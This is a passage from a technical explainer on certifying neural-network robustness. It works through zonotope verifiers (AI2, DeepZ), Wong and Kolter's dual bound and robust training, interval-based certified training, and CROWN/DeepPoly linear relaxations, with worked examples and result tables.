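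Zonotopes suit neural networks because they pass through linear layers without losing precision. Their constants and coefficients are simply multiplied by the layer's weights. Boxes can lose precision in these layers. Suppose a network computes x in one unit and −x in another, then adds them. The result is always 0, but if x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic adds [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and gets [−1, 1]. A zonotope represents both units with the same noise symbol, so the two expressions cancel and the result is exactly 0.

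### Cut, transform and join

When a unit is unstable, its ReLU bends the set of values, so no zonotope can represent the result exactly. AI2 handles the ReLUs in a layer one at a time. It cuts the shape where the unit's input is 0, leaves the positive part as it is, and sets the unit's coordinate to 0 throughout the negative part. Then it encloses both parts in one new shape, an operation called a join.

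In the four-point example, r can be negative or positive, so a ReLU applied to r is unstable. Half a zonotope is usually not a zonotope, and AI2 has to enclose each half in a slightly larger one. It does this by restricting e2 to [0, 1] for the positive half and to [−1, 0] for the negative half. The ReLU then flattens the negative half into the line r = 0, which already lies inside the positive half's zonotope, so the join adds nothing. The final zonotope still contains points where r is as low as −1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. AI2 could not use it to prove that the first output is at least 0. But the difference between the outputs is

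q − r = 2 + e3 − e2,

which is never negative when e2 is at most 1. This proves that the second output is at least as large as the first.

The same procedure covers the other layers of a convolutional network. A convolution is a linear layer whose weight matrix contains many zeros and repeats the same few weights, so it needs no new rule. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small block. For a 2 × 2 block, AI2 considers four cases, one for each position that could hold the largest value, and joins the four results.

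Joining can lose too much. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give an example with two inputs v and w, each between 0 and 1. The hidden units receive

s = v − 3w + 1
t = 3w + 1,

and the margin of the correct class works out as

4.2 − 2·ReLU(s) − 0.1·t.

The margin's true minimum is 0.1, at v = 1 and w = 0. After the join, AI2's zonotope contains a point where both classes score 1.2, so the margin there is 0 and the proof fails. If the two halves stay separate through the last layer, neither contains such a point and the proof succeeds.

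AI2 can therefore also use several zonotopes instead of one. Each unstable ReLU could double the number of zonotopes, so the user sets a limit. When the number exceeds that limit, AI2 repeatedly joins two zonotopes whose bounding boxes have centres close together.

### A cheaper rule for the ReLU

The join is slow as well as imprecise. Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced a verifier called DeepZ that avoids the join by handling each ReLU without splitting the set (*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, 2018).

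Consider the graph of a ReLU whose input x ranges from l to u, with l < 0 < u. It runs flat along zero from l to 0 and then rises to the point (u, u). DeepZ encloses this bent line in a parallelogram with vertical sides at l and u and a sloping top and bottom. The bottom edge is the line λx, for some slope λ between 0 and 1, and the top edge is parallel to it, just high enough to cover both ends of the graph. A slope of 0 gives the box that interval arithmetic would use. Singh and colleagues proved that the area is smallest when λ = u/(u − l), where the top edge touches both ends of the graph. For an unstable ReLU, the rule is

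output = λx + μ + μ·e_new
λ = u/(u − l)
μ = −u·l/(2(u − l)).

Here x is the full expression for the input, including all its noise symbols. The term λx keeps these symbols in the output, so the output still rises and falls with the input. The new symbol e_new covers the parallelogram's height of 2μ. Stable ReLUs, whose inputs are either always positive or never positive, need no approximation. They output x in the first case and 0 in the second.

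For Anderson and colleagues' network, the input s ranges from −2 to 2, so λ and μ are both 0.5. The resulting lower bound on the margin is 0.1, which is the exact minimum, so DeepZ needs only one zonotope where AI2 needed two.

The smallest parallelogram does not always give the best final margin. Singh and colleagues could have minimised the volume of the whole zonotope instead, but this would have taken too much computation. Their rule treats each unit separately, and the time per unit is proportional to the number of noise symbols. They derived similar rules for the sigmoid and tanh, two smooth alternatives to the ReLU.

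DeepZ also accounts for floating-point rounding errors, which are a problem for many verifiers. It replaces each coefficient with a tiny interval, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and adds an allowance for errors that depend on the order of additions. Its certificates therefore hold for floating-point arithmetic as well as exact real arithmetic.

### The small network again

In the two-pixel network from the earlier sections, a lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and b between 0.125 and 0.875. Interval arithmetic applies the ReLU to both ends of each range and gets [0, 0.5] for ReLU(a) and [0.125, 0.875] for ReLU(b). The scores follow:

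y1 = −2·ReLU(a) lies in [−1, 0]
y2 = ReLU(b) − ReLU(a) lies in [−0.375, 0.875].

Since y1 could be as high as 0 and y2 as low as −0.375, the lower bound on the margin is −0.375 and the proof fails. Both ranges are exact. The score y2 does drop to −0.375 at the corner x0 = x1 = 0.25, but y1 is −1 there. The proof fails only because the intervals don't show which values of y1 and y2 occur together.

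For DeepZ, each pixel gets a noise symbol:

x0 = 0.125 + 0.125e1
x1 = 0.5 + 0.25e2.

The linear layer turns these into

a = 0.25e1 − 0.25e2
b = 0.5 − 0.125e1 + 0.25e2.

The ReLU on b is always active and changes nothing. For a, the bounds l = −0.5 and u = 0.5 give λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.125, so the rule replaces ReLU(a) with

0.125 + 0.125e1 − 0.125e2 + 0.125e3.

The margin is ReLU(a) + ReLU(b). When the two expressions are added, e1 cancels completely and e2 partly:

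margin = 0.625 + 0.125e2 + 0.125e3

It therefore lies in [0.375, 0.875], and the network chooses class 2 throughout the box. The lower bound matches the exact minimum from the two-case calculation.

| Quantity | True range | Intervals | DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a) | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [−0.25, 0.5] |
| y1 | [−1, 0] | [−1, 0] | [−1, 0.5] |
| y2 | [−0.375, 0.875] | [−0.375, 0.875] | [−0.375, 1.125] |
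| margin | [0.375, 0.875] | [−0.375, 1.875] | [0.375, 0.875] |

DeepZ's ranges for the individual scores are wider than those from intervals because its parallelogram includes negative outputs. It still succeeds because a zonotope keeps track of which quantities move together, and subtracting one score from the other uses this information.

Intervals can also prove this case if the program subtracts the scores symbolically before it inserts any numbers, which gives the same lower bound of 0.125 as bound tightening in Reluplex. This helps only with the last layer, and in a deep network intervals also lose the relations between units at every earlier layer. They remain useful because they need so little computation, especially for training networks that are easy to verify.

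### What AI2 could prove

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained one convolutional network and seven fully connected ones, and selected ten images. The larger of the two convolutional networks had about 53,000 units.

The networks were tested for robustness to brightening. For a bound δ, every pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ may take any value from its current one up to 1, and all other pixels stay fixed. With δ = 0.2, a pixel at 0.85 may rise to any value up to 1, while a pixel at 0.6 stays at 0.6. Each bright pixel can change independently of the others, as might happen when a shadow covers part of a picture. In one image of an 8, with δ = 0.085, 84 pixels were bright enough to change, which allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different images in 64-bit arithmetic. Six bounds from 0.001 to 0.085 gave 60 claims for each network.

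On the convolutional MNIST network, AI2 needed at most a minute and a half per claim. With boxes it proved nothing at δ = 0.025 or above, but with zonotopes it proved 80% of the claims at both 0.025 and 0.045. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network it took up to an hour, and zonotopes had a smaller advantage. At the two largest bounds, boxes and zonotopes proved the same claims. On the largest fully connected networks, with nine layers of 200 units, boxes proved 11 of the 60 MNIST claims and single zonotopes proved 43. For CIFAR-10, boxes proved 25 and single zonotopes proved 35.

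The researchers also ran Reluplex on the fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per claim. Up to 600 units, both programs usually finished within minutes and proved roughly the same claims. Beyond that size, Reluplex often ran out of time:

| Network | Units | Proved by AI2, up to 64 zonotopes | Proved by Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 200 | 1,200 | 57 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
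| 9 layers of 200 | 1,800 | 45 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Without the time limit, Reluplex often needed more than 24 hours for claims that AI2 had proved in minutes. But the table counts only proofs, so it omits the counterexamples that Reluplex found for some claims about the largest network. AI2 can prove claims but cannot refute them.

Anderson and colleagues combined the two kinds of search in a program called Charon. It first uses an attack to look for a counterexample, then tries a proof with boxes or zonotopes. If both fail, it splits the input region in two and repeats the procedure on each part, since smaller regions lead to tighter shapes. Charon solved 16.6 times as many of their test problems as Reluplex did.

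Robustness to brightening is a weaker property than robustness across the ℓ∞ ball. Brightening changes no pixel by more than δ, so every brightened image lies in the ball of radius δ, but the ball also contains images in which pixels get darker or the background changes. MNIST digits are white on black, so brightening affects only part of the pen stroke. A brightening proof for δ = 0.085 therefore does not cover most of the ball of that radius.

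### Larger networks and the full ball

Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on full ℓ∞ balls around the first 100 test images of each collection. DeepZ was much faster and more precise than AI2 on a fully connected MNIST network with 610 units. It also proved the same share of claims as Fast-Lin, a method based on linear bounds, and ran up to 2.5 times as fast. The table gives DeepZ's results for the largest networks.

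| Collection | Hidden units | ε | Claims proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

The running time rises with ε because a larger ball makes more ReLUs unstable, and each of these adds a noise symbol. The high percentages depend on training as well as on the verifier, since all the networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, which uses the same kind of shapes. The CIFAR-10 radius of 0.006 is also small. It is about 1.5 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, while the common choice is eight steps.

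Depth is another difficulty because errors from one layer enter the next. An experiment in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) repeatedly fed a network's output zonotope back in as its next input. With three-layer networks, the zonotopes stayed finite in all 60 runs. With eight-layer networks, their median size exceeded a million after eleven rounds, and 26 of the 60 runs failed. The program also had to limit the number of noise symbols after every round, which can enlarge a zonotope further.

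Zonotopes are still regularly used. CORA, the verification toolbox that *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies to language models, uses them to follow a set of inputs through a network. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) builds on them to study robustness beyond the neighbourhood of one input, and also adds one new symbol per unstable ReLU. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) extends the layer rules to errors from storing a network's numbers at low precision.

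### Input sets other than a ball

AI2's layer rules work for any input zonotope. An ℓ∞ ball is a zonotope in which every pixel has its own noise symbol. If all pixels share one symbol, the zonotope describes an image that gets lighter or darker as a whole. An ℓ2 ball is round, so any zonotope that encloses it also includes images outside the ball.

Gehr and colleagues used this freedom to compare three defences against the fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves the image in one computed direction. Their input set was a line segment from the original image in that direction, which needs only one noise symbol. For each of 20 MNIST images, they searched for the longest segment on which AI2 could prove robustness. The average length was 0.026 for the undefended network, 0.031 and 0.042 for two defences based on single-step attacks, and 0.209 for adversarial training with a multi-step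 attack. These proofs cover only one direction per image, so an attack in another direction could still succeed.

The researchers also expected that sets of zonotopes could enclose rotated and shifted images, because rotations and shifts have few parameters, but their experiments did not include such images.

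## How do Wong and Kolter bound the worst case and train against it?

DeepZ did best on networks that researchers had trained to be easy to verify. Wong and Kolter aimed mainly to train such networks. They needed a lower bound on the margin that was quick to compute and that ordinary gradient-based training could raise. They derived one from linear programming theory, but their method never runs a linear programming solver.

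### From a bent shape to a linear program

The adversarial polytope is the set of all score vectors that a network outputs for images in the ℓ∞ ball. In the two-pixel network, the half of the box with a ≥ 0 produces a filled triangle of scores (y1, y2) with corners at (0, 0.375), (−1, −0.375) and (0, 0.625). In the other half, y1 is 0 and y2 ranges from 0.375 to 0.875, which adds a spike above the triangle. The combined shape is not convex, because the point (−0.5, 0.25) lies halfway between the tip of the spike and the lowest corner, but no image in the box produces it. Deep networks have far more complicated shapes, and finding the exact worst margin on them takes the kind of case splitting that Reluplex does.

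Wong and Kolter enclose this shape in a larger convex one. For each unstable ReLU with input t between l and u, they replace the equation r = max(0, t) with three inequalities:

r ≥ 0
r ≥ t
r ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

The first two follow the arms of the bent graph, and the third is the straight line joining its ends. Together they describe a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph. It has half the area of DeepZ's parallelogram. The mixed-integer encoding gives the same triangle when its switches can take any value between 0 and 1.

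Finding the smallest margin is now a linear program. The ball gives two linear inequalities per pixel, the layers give linear equations, each unstable ReLU gives a triangle defined by three linear inequalities, and the margin is the difference between two scores. In the two-pixel network, the program minimises r + b over the box, where r must be at least 0, at least a, and at most 0.5a + 0.25. The answer is 0.375, which is the true minimum. In larger networks, the answer is usually below the true minimum.

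Solving such a program for every image and every rival class would take far too long, especially in training, which goes through all the images many times.

### Duality and the backward pass

Every linear program that minimizes a quantity has a dual, a second problem of finding the best provable lower bound on that minimum. Multiplying the original inequalities by non-negative numbers and adding them up proves a bound. Any permitted choice of multipliers, called a feasible dual solution, gives a valid bound, because a sum of true inequalities is true. A poor choice only makes the bound lower. In the two-pixel network, adding half of r ≥ 0 to half of r ≥ a gives r ≥ 0.5a. The margin r + b is therefore at least 0.5a + b = 0.5x1 + 0.25. Since x1 is at least 0.25, the margin is at least 0.375.

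The main theorem of Wong and Kolter shows that a single backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution. The pass starts with the coefficients of the margin, which are 1 for the correct class, −1 for the rival and 0 for all others. It then works back towards the pixels:

- At a linear layer, multiply the coefficients by the transpose of the weight matrix W.
- At an active ReLU, keep the coefficient. At an inactive one, replace it with 0.
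- At an unstable ReLU, multiply a negative coefficient by u/(u − l), and a positive one by any number α between 0 and 1.

The last rule treats the signs differently because a positive coefficient requires a lower bound on the ReLU's output, and every line αt with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the graph. A negative coefficient requires an upper bound, and the triangle's only upper edge is the sloping one. Otherwise, the pass is the same as backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in training.

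Write v for the coefficients that arrive at the pixels and x for the unperturbed image. The lower bound on the margin is

J = v·x + k − ε‖v‖₁ − s.

Here k adds up the constants of all layers, each multiplied by its coefficient. The term s is the cost of using the top edges. Each unstable ReLU whose coefficient is negative adds |l| times the size of that coefficient after the multiplication by u/(u − l). (Wong and Kolter write the same formula with the signs of the coefficients reversed.)

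The term ε‖v‖₁ accounts for the noise ball. It is the amount by which v·x falls when every pixel moves by ε against the sign of its coefficient. For other ℓp balls, the dual norm replaces the ℓ1 norm, so an ℓ2 ball uses the ℓ2 norm and an ℓ1 ball uses the ℓ∞ norm.

Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l) at every unstable ReLU instead of searching for the best value. This is the same factor as for negative coefficients, so the backward pass is linear. The lower line is then parallel to the top edge, and the two lines form DeepZ's parallelogram. The fixed slope is faster than a search but loses the triangle's advantage. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) lists the two methods and Fast-Lin as equivalent. This equivalence explains why DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved the same share of claims in the earlier comparison.

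In the two-pixel network, ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) both start with the coefficient 1. The input a ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so its slope is 0.5, while the active ReLU on b keeps its coefficient. The coefficients at the pixels are

x0: 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 0
x1: 0.5 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 0.5.

The box has its centre at (0.125, 0.5), so v·x is 0.25. The constants give k = 0.5 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.125 = 0.25. The pixels have different ranges here, so each coefficient counts with its own pixel's radius, and the noise term is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. No coefficient at the unstable ReLU is negative, so s is 0. The bound is

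J = 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.375,

again the exact minimum. Any α from 0.5 to 1 would give the same result. With α = 0.25 the bound would be 0.25, and with α = 0 it would be 0.125, both valid but looser.

### Bounds for the hidden layers

The slopes depend on l and u, so the program must compute those first. Since the formula bounds any linear function of a layer's outputs, the program can treat a hidden layer as the output and bound each of its units from below and above. For a unit in the first layer with weights w and constant c, the bounds are w·x + c − ε‖w‖₁ and w·x + c + ε‖w‖₁. These bounds determine which ReLUs in that layer are unstable and what slopes they have. The program uses this information to bound the second layer, then repeats the process for each later layer.

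This part takes the most computation because it needs one pass for every input value and one for every unstable ReLU. Wong and Kolter called it completely infeasible for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs at much higher resolution.

Interval arithmetic would take far less computation, but Wong and Kolter found it almost useless on a random network with four hidden layers of 100 units. For one input ball, the first output's actual range was 1.81 to 1.85, and their own outer shape was only slightly larger. Interval arithmetic gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47.

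### Training on the bound

Classifiers commonly learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the margins:

loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), summed over the rival classes i.

Wong and Kolter replace each margin mᵢ in the loss with its lower bound Jᵢ. Smaller margins mean a larger loss, so this robust loss is at least as large as the loss on any image in the ball. For the two-pixel network, the loss is about 0.43 on the unperturbed image and 0.52 with the bound. Every step of the calculation is differentiable, including the hidden-layer bounds, so standard training software can reduce the robust loss.

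Training sometimes failed to converge when it began with the full radius. For MNIST, starting at ε = 0.05 and raising it to 0.1 over the first half of training solved this. Training took about five hours on one GPU and used between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training.

Training also changes the network in ways that make the bound more accurate. In the MNIST network, few ReLUs remained unstable, and about 90% of the ReLUs in the third layer were always inactive. The bound from the backward pass was then very close to the exact solution of the linear program. The gap was much wider on random and ordinarily trained networks.

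The next table compares ordinary and robust training. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street, and the activity data come from smartphone sensors. All figures are test error rates. "Attacked" means the error under projected gradient descent, and the last column gives the proved upper limit on the error under any attack within the ball.

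| Data | ε | Ordinary training | Ordinary, attacked | Robust training | Robust, attacked | Robust, proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07% | 81.68% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 9.36% | 81.85% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Activity | 0.05 | 4.95% | 63.82% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 16.01% | 83.43% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The MNIST limit of 5.82% was a large improvement on 35%, the only comparable figure at the time. Robust training made the networks less accurate on unperturbed images, most of all on Fashion-MNIST, where the error more than doubled. The method gives useful limits only after robust training. For ordinarily trained networks, the limit was 100% on all three image collections.

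### A detector with false alarms

The bound can also screen new images whose true label is unknown. The detector treats the predicted class as correct and uses J to try to certify that changing each pixel by at most ε cannot change the prediction. It flags any image it cannot certify. If an attacker made a certified image by changing each pixel of a correctly classified original by at most ε, the original must have the same predicted class, so the attack failed. The detector therefore flags every successful attack within the ε ball.

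The detector also flags some untouched images, either because they lie close to a class boundary or because the bound is too loose. On the robust MNIST network, it flags at most 5.82% of the untouched test images. On the ordinarily trained network, it would flag every correctly classified one, so it is useless there.

### Why looser bounds train better networks

Interval bounds usually work better for training than tighter bounds do, even though a tighter bound certifies more images on a given network. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the margins from interval arithmetic alone and trains on the resulting loss. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five kinds of bound and measured the share of images they could certify at ε = 0.3. They also scored how tight each bound was on an ordinarily trained network, with a higher score meaning that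 the bound certified more images across a range of radii.

| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox, intervals only at unstable ReLUs | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, intervals for hidden layers | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ's parallelogram | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

CROWN, the subject of the next section, chooses the lower line at each unstable ReLU according to the values of l and u.

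With a perfect training procedure, this could not happen for hBox. Its bounds are provably at least as good as interval bounds on every network, so the best network for intervals would do at least as well with hBox. Jovanović and colleagues therefore looked for obstacles to gradient descent, which improves the weights in many small steps, and found two.

One is discontinuity. Take the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight. Its true minimum is 1 for every w up to 1. But when w rises past 0, CROWN switches to a different lower line, and its bound drops from 1 to 0. The gradient just before the drop does not reflect it. In a large network, such jumps can occur at every ReLU.

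The parallelogram has no jumps, but it is sensitive to small changes in the weights, which is the other obstacle. Its slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of two quantities that depend on the weights, and each further layer builds new ratios from the earlier ones. As the first layer's weights shift, the final bound varies as a ratio of polynomials, whereas interval bounds vary piecewise linearly. For a network with three linear layers of 100 units each, the degree of these polynomials could be as high as 60,000. Ratios of such polynomials can have many local optima in which training gets stuck.

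Both obstacles appeared in real training runs, but that did not show that they caused the poor results. Balauca, Müller and colleagues tested this more directly in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024). They kept the bounds the same but averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and flattens small dips. With ordinary gradients, training with intervals reached a certified accuracy of 91.23%, and training with DeepPoly, which uses the same relaxation as CROWN, reached 90.04%. With one form of smoothing, DeepPoly rose to 91.88% and intervals fell to 90.46%. This reversal is good evidence that optimisation was the main problem. But the gain over ordinary interval training was small, and the amount of smoothing must be chosen carefully, because too little leaves the dips and too much flattens the loss almost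 completely.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines what interval training does to the network. It defines tightness differently, as the width of the smallest box around the true outputs divided by the width of the interval box. For two linear layers, the first width is proportional to |W₂W₁| and the second to |W₂||W₁|, where the bars replace every entry with its absolute value. In the first product, positive and negative contributions can cancel before the bars apply. The ratio is 1 only if nothing cancels, which requires all paths from a given input to a given output to have the same sign. This is a severe restriction. In a 10 × 10 combined matrix, for example, only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely. Mao and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean.

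In their experiments, interval training raised the ratio to as high as 0.98, so the intervals were almost exact, while adversarial training barely changed it. Interval training thus makes networks easy to certify by restricting what they can compute, which greatly reduces their ordinary accuracy. Wider networks lose less accuracy. Adding layers helped only up to seven, after which even the certified accuracy on the training images fell.

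### Combining attacks with intervals

Most certified training still relies on intervals, according to *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), but the leading methods soften them. An attack finds one bad image in the ball, so the loss on that image is at most the true worst-case loss. The interval loss is at least the true worst case, and often far above it. The newer methods aim somewhere in between:

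- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses, α times the interval loss plus 1 − α times the adversarial loss.
- CC-IBP averages the margins in the same way before it computes the loss.
- SABR runs an attack first, then propagates intervals from a small box around the image that the attack found, inside the full ball.
- TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.

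A loss of this kind can be lower than the true worst case, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. The guarantee comes from a separate verifier run after training, usually a complete one that may take several minutes per image.

Mao and colleagues compared three kinds of training on CIFAR-10 with a four-layer convolutional network. The tightness column uses their ratio. They did not report certified accuracy for adversarial training.

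| ε | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 81.2% | 0.001 | |
| 2/255 | SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 69.3% | 0.007 | |
| 8/255 | SABR | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

SABR's weaker restriction improves both accuracies at the smaller radius but hardly changes the certified accuracy at the larger one. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, similarly found that loosening the restriction helps most at small radii, and that doing it carelessly can lower certified accuracy, especially at large radii.

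Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, which is an adversarially trained network. A second network, the student, learns to imitate it. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which combines CC-IBP with a penalty on the distance between the two networks' features, the values that enter the last layer. For the student, the penalty uses a mixture of its features under attack and their interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CC-Dist raised ordinary accuracy by 1.8 percentage points and certified accuracy by 0.9, even though the verifier could certify the teacher on only 1.2% of a sample of 500 images. The teacher classified 88% of the test images correctly. At ε = 8/255, ordinary accuracy rose by about a point and certified accuracy did not change significantly.

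*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which compares class probabilities instead of features. It trains the student to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one, while a standard interval loss makes the student certifiable. The ordinary adversarial loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large the margin already is, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target, which may make training smoother.

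With the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was on average 3.5 points higher than CC-Dist's, and its ordinary accuracy was 1.7 points lower. But the settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and at ε = 2/255 CC-Dist certified only 59.8% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 64.6% in its original publication. AD-CERT's certified accuracy was on average 0.37 points higher than the best published results for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a larger collection of small photographs.

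Differences of this size are hard to interpret, because tuning can matter more than the method. Kaulen and colleagues searched for better settings for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, with 300 trials for each method and benchmark. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, better settings alone raised SABR's ordinary and certified accuracy by more than a point each, and CROWN-IBP's ordinary accuracy by nearly six points. Researchers had commonly tuned on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on held-out training images instead, the results were worse in every case, so earlier publications had overestimated how well these networks perform on new images. At ε = 8/255, all four methods performed about equally well, and plain IBP was among the best when ordinary accuracy had priority.

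## How do CROWN and DeepPoly bound a network with linear functions?

Wong and Kolter's method used one fixed slope at every unstable ReLU and covered no other activation functions. Two closely related methods removed both restrictions. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. Both methods enclose each activation function between two straight lines, then work backwards through the layers to get a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin over the input set. Its smallest value there is a valid lower bound on the margin.

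### Substituting backwards

Suppose we know that the margin is at least A·z + d, where z is the vector of a hidden layer's outputs, A is a vector of coefficients and d is a constant. At the last hidden layer, the margin equals A·z + d, with A being the correct class's row of weights minus the rival's, and d the correct class's bias minus the rival's. Each output is zᵢ = σ(tᵢ), where σ is the activation function and tᵢ is its input.

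The sign of Aᵢ again decides which line the program needs: the lower one if Aᵢ is positive, the upper one if it is negative. Write sᵢtᵢ + rᵢ for the chosen line. Replacing every σ(tᵢ) by its line can only lower the total, so the result is still a valid bound. The inputs t come from the layer before, t = Wz′ + c, and substituting this gives new coefficients and a new constant:

A′ = (A∘s)W
d′ = d + A·r + (A∘s)·c

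The symbol ∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two lists. The program repeats this step for every layer until z′ is the image. For ReLUs, this procedure is the backward pass of Wong and Kolter, except that the lower line can be chosen freely.

Singh and colleagues demonstrate DeepPoly on a network with two hidden layers. Its inputs p and q each lie between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes g = ReLU(p + q) and h = ReLU(p − q), and the scores are

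y1 = ReLU(g + h) + ReLU(g − h) + 1
y2 = ReLU(g − h).

Both p + q and p − q range from −2 to 2, so the upper line for g and h is 0.5t + 1. Take the constant 0 as the lower line. To find out how large g + h can get, substitute the upper lines:

g + h ≤ 0.5(p + q) + 1 + 0.5(p − q) + 1 = p + 2 ≤ 3

Interval arithmetic would add the two maxima of 2 and get 4, but the true maximum is 2. For the margin, the term ReLU(g − h) cancels and leaves ReLU(g + h) + 1. The lower lines imply that g + h is never negative, so this ReLU is active and the margin is at least 1, which is its exact minimum. Bounding the scores separately would not prove that the margin is positive, because DeepPoly's lower bound for y1 is 1 and its upper bound for y2 is 2.

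DeepPoly stores an interval for each unit, plus one lower and one upper inequality in terms of earlier units. The triangle relaxation has two lower edges, but Singh and colleagues keep only one, since keeping both could make the number of inequalities grow very quickly over many layers. Their program also accounts for floating-point rounding.

### The minimum over the ball

At the pixels, the program has a bound A⁰·x′ + d⁰ that holds for every image x′ in the ball around x. Its smallest value over an ℓp ball has a closed form:

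A⁰·x + d⁰ − ε‖A⁰‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. Applied to the coefficients of a linear function, it measures how far an input change of ℓp size 1 can move the function's value. For two pixels with coefficients 3 and −4 and a radius of 0.1, an ℓ∞ change can move both pixels by the full 0.1 and lower the value by 0.7. An ℓ2 change can lower it by 0.5. An ℓ1 change can lower it by 0.4, by changing only the second pixel. The same backward pass therefore works for all the norms, provided that the lines are valid for the ball being used.

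As in Wong and Kolter's method, the program must first compute the range [l, u] of every hidden unit's input. For a network with m layers of n units each and n outputs, the number of operations grows as m²n³. This is polynomial, whereas an exact search takes exponential time in the worst case.

Zhang and colleagues mostly report a certified radius, the largest ε for which the proof succeeds. The radius has no direct formula, because changing ε changes all the ranges and hence the lines. Their program tries a radius, raises it after a success, lowers it after a failure, and stops when the largest radius that succeeded is close enough to the smallest that failed.

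### Enclosing sigmoid and tanh

Sigmoid and tanh have S-shaped graphs, which bend upwards to the left of 0 and downwards to the right. If the whole input range lies to the right of 0, the straight line between the curve's end points over that range stays below the curve, and any tangent stays above it. If the range lies to the left, the line stays above the curve and any tangent stays below it.

If the range includes 0, neither line works directly. CROWN draws the upper line from the left end of the graph so that it just touches the curve somewhere to the right of 0, and the lower line from the right end so that it touches the curve to the left of 0. It finds the points of contact by binary search. If the point of contact would lie outside the range, the line through both end points is enough. For an input between −1 and 1, for example,

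0.816t − 0.055 ≤ tanh(t) ≤ 0.816t + 0.055.

The same construction gives the two lines for arctan, and the backward substitution stays the same. CROWN can also use parabolas instead of lines, but the final minimisation then needs an iterative optimiser. Zhang and colleagues report results for this version only on two-layer networks.

### Which lower line?

For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is fixed, but the lower line αt can have any slope between 0 and 1. In the two-pixel network from the earlier sections, the margin is ReLU(a) + b, so the bound is

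αa + b = (2α − 1)x0 + (1 − α)x1 + 0.25α + 0.125.

The coefficient of x1 is never negative, so the worst case has x1 = 0.25. The coefficient of x0 changes sign at α = 0.5. When α < 0.5, the worst case has x0 = 0.25 and the bound is 0.125 + 0.5α. When α ≥ 0.5, the worst case has x0 = 0 and the bound is 0.375, the exact minimum. Choosing α = 0 therefore loses two thirds of the margin. In a larger network, a similar loss can make the proof fail for a claim that better slopes would prove.

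CROWN sets α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the two lines, which is

(u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2.

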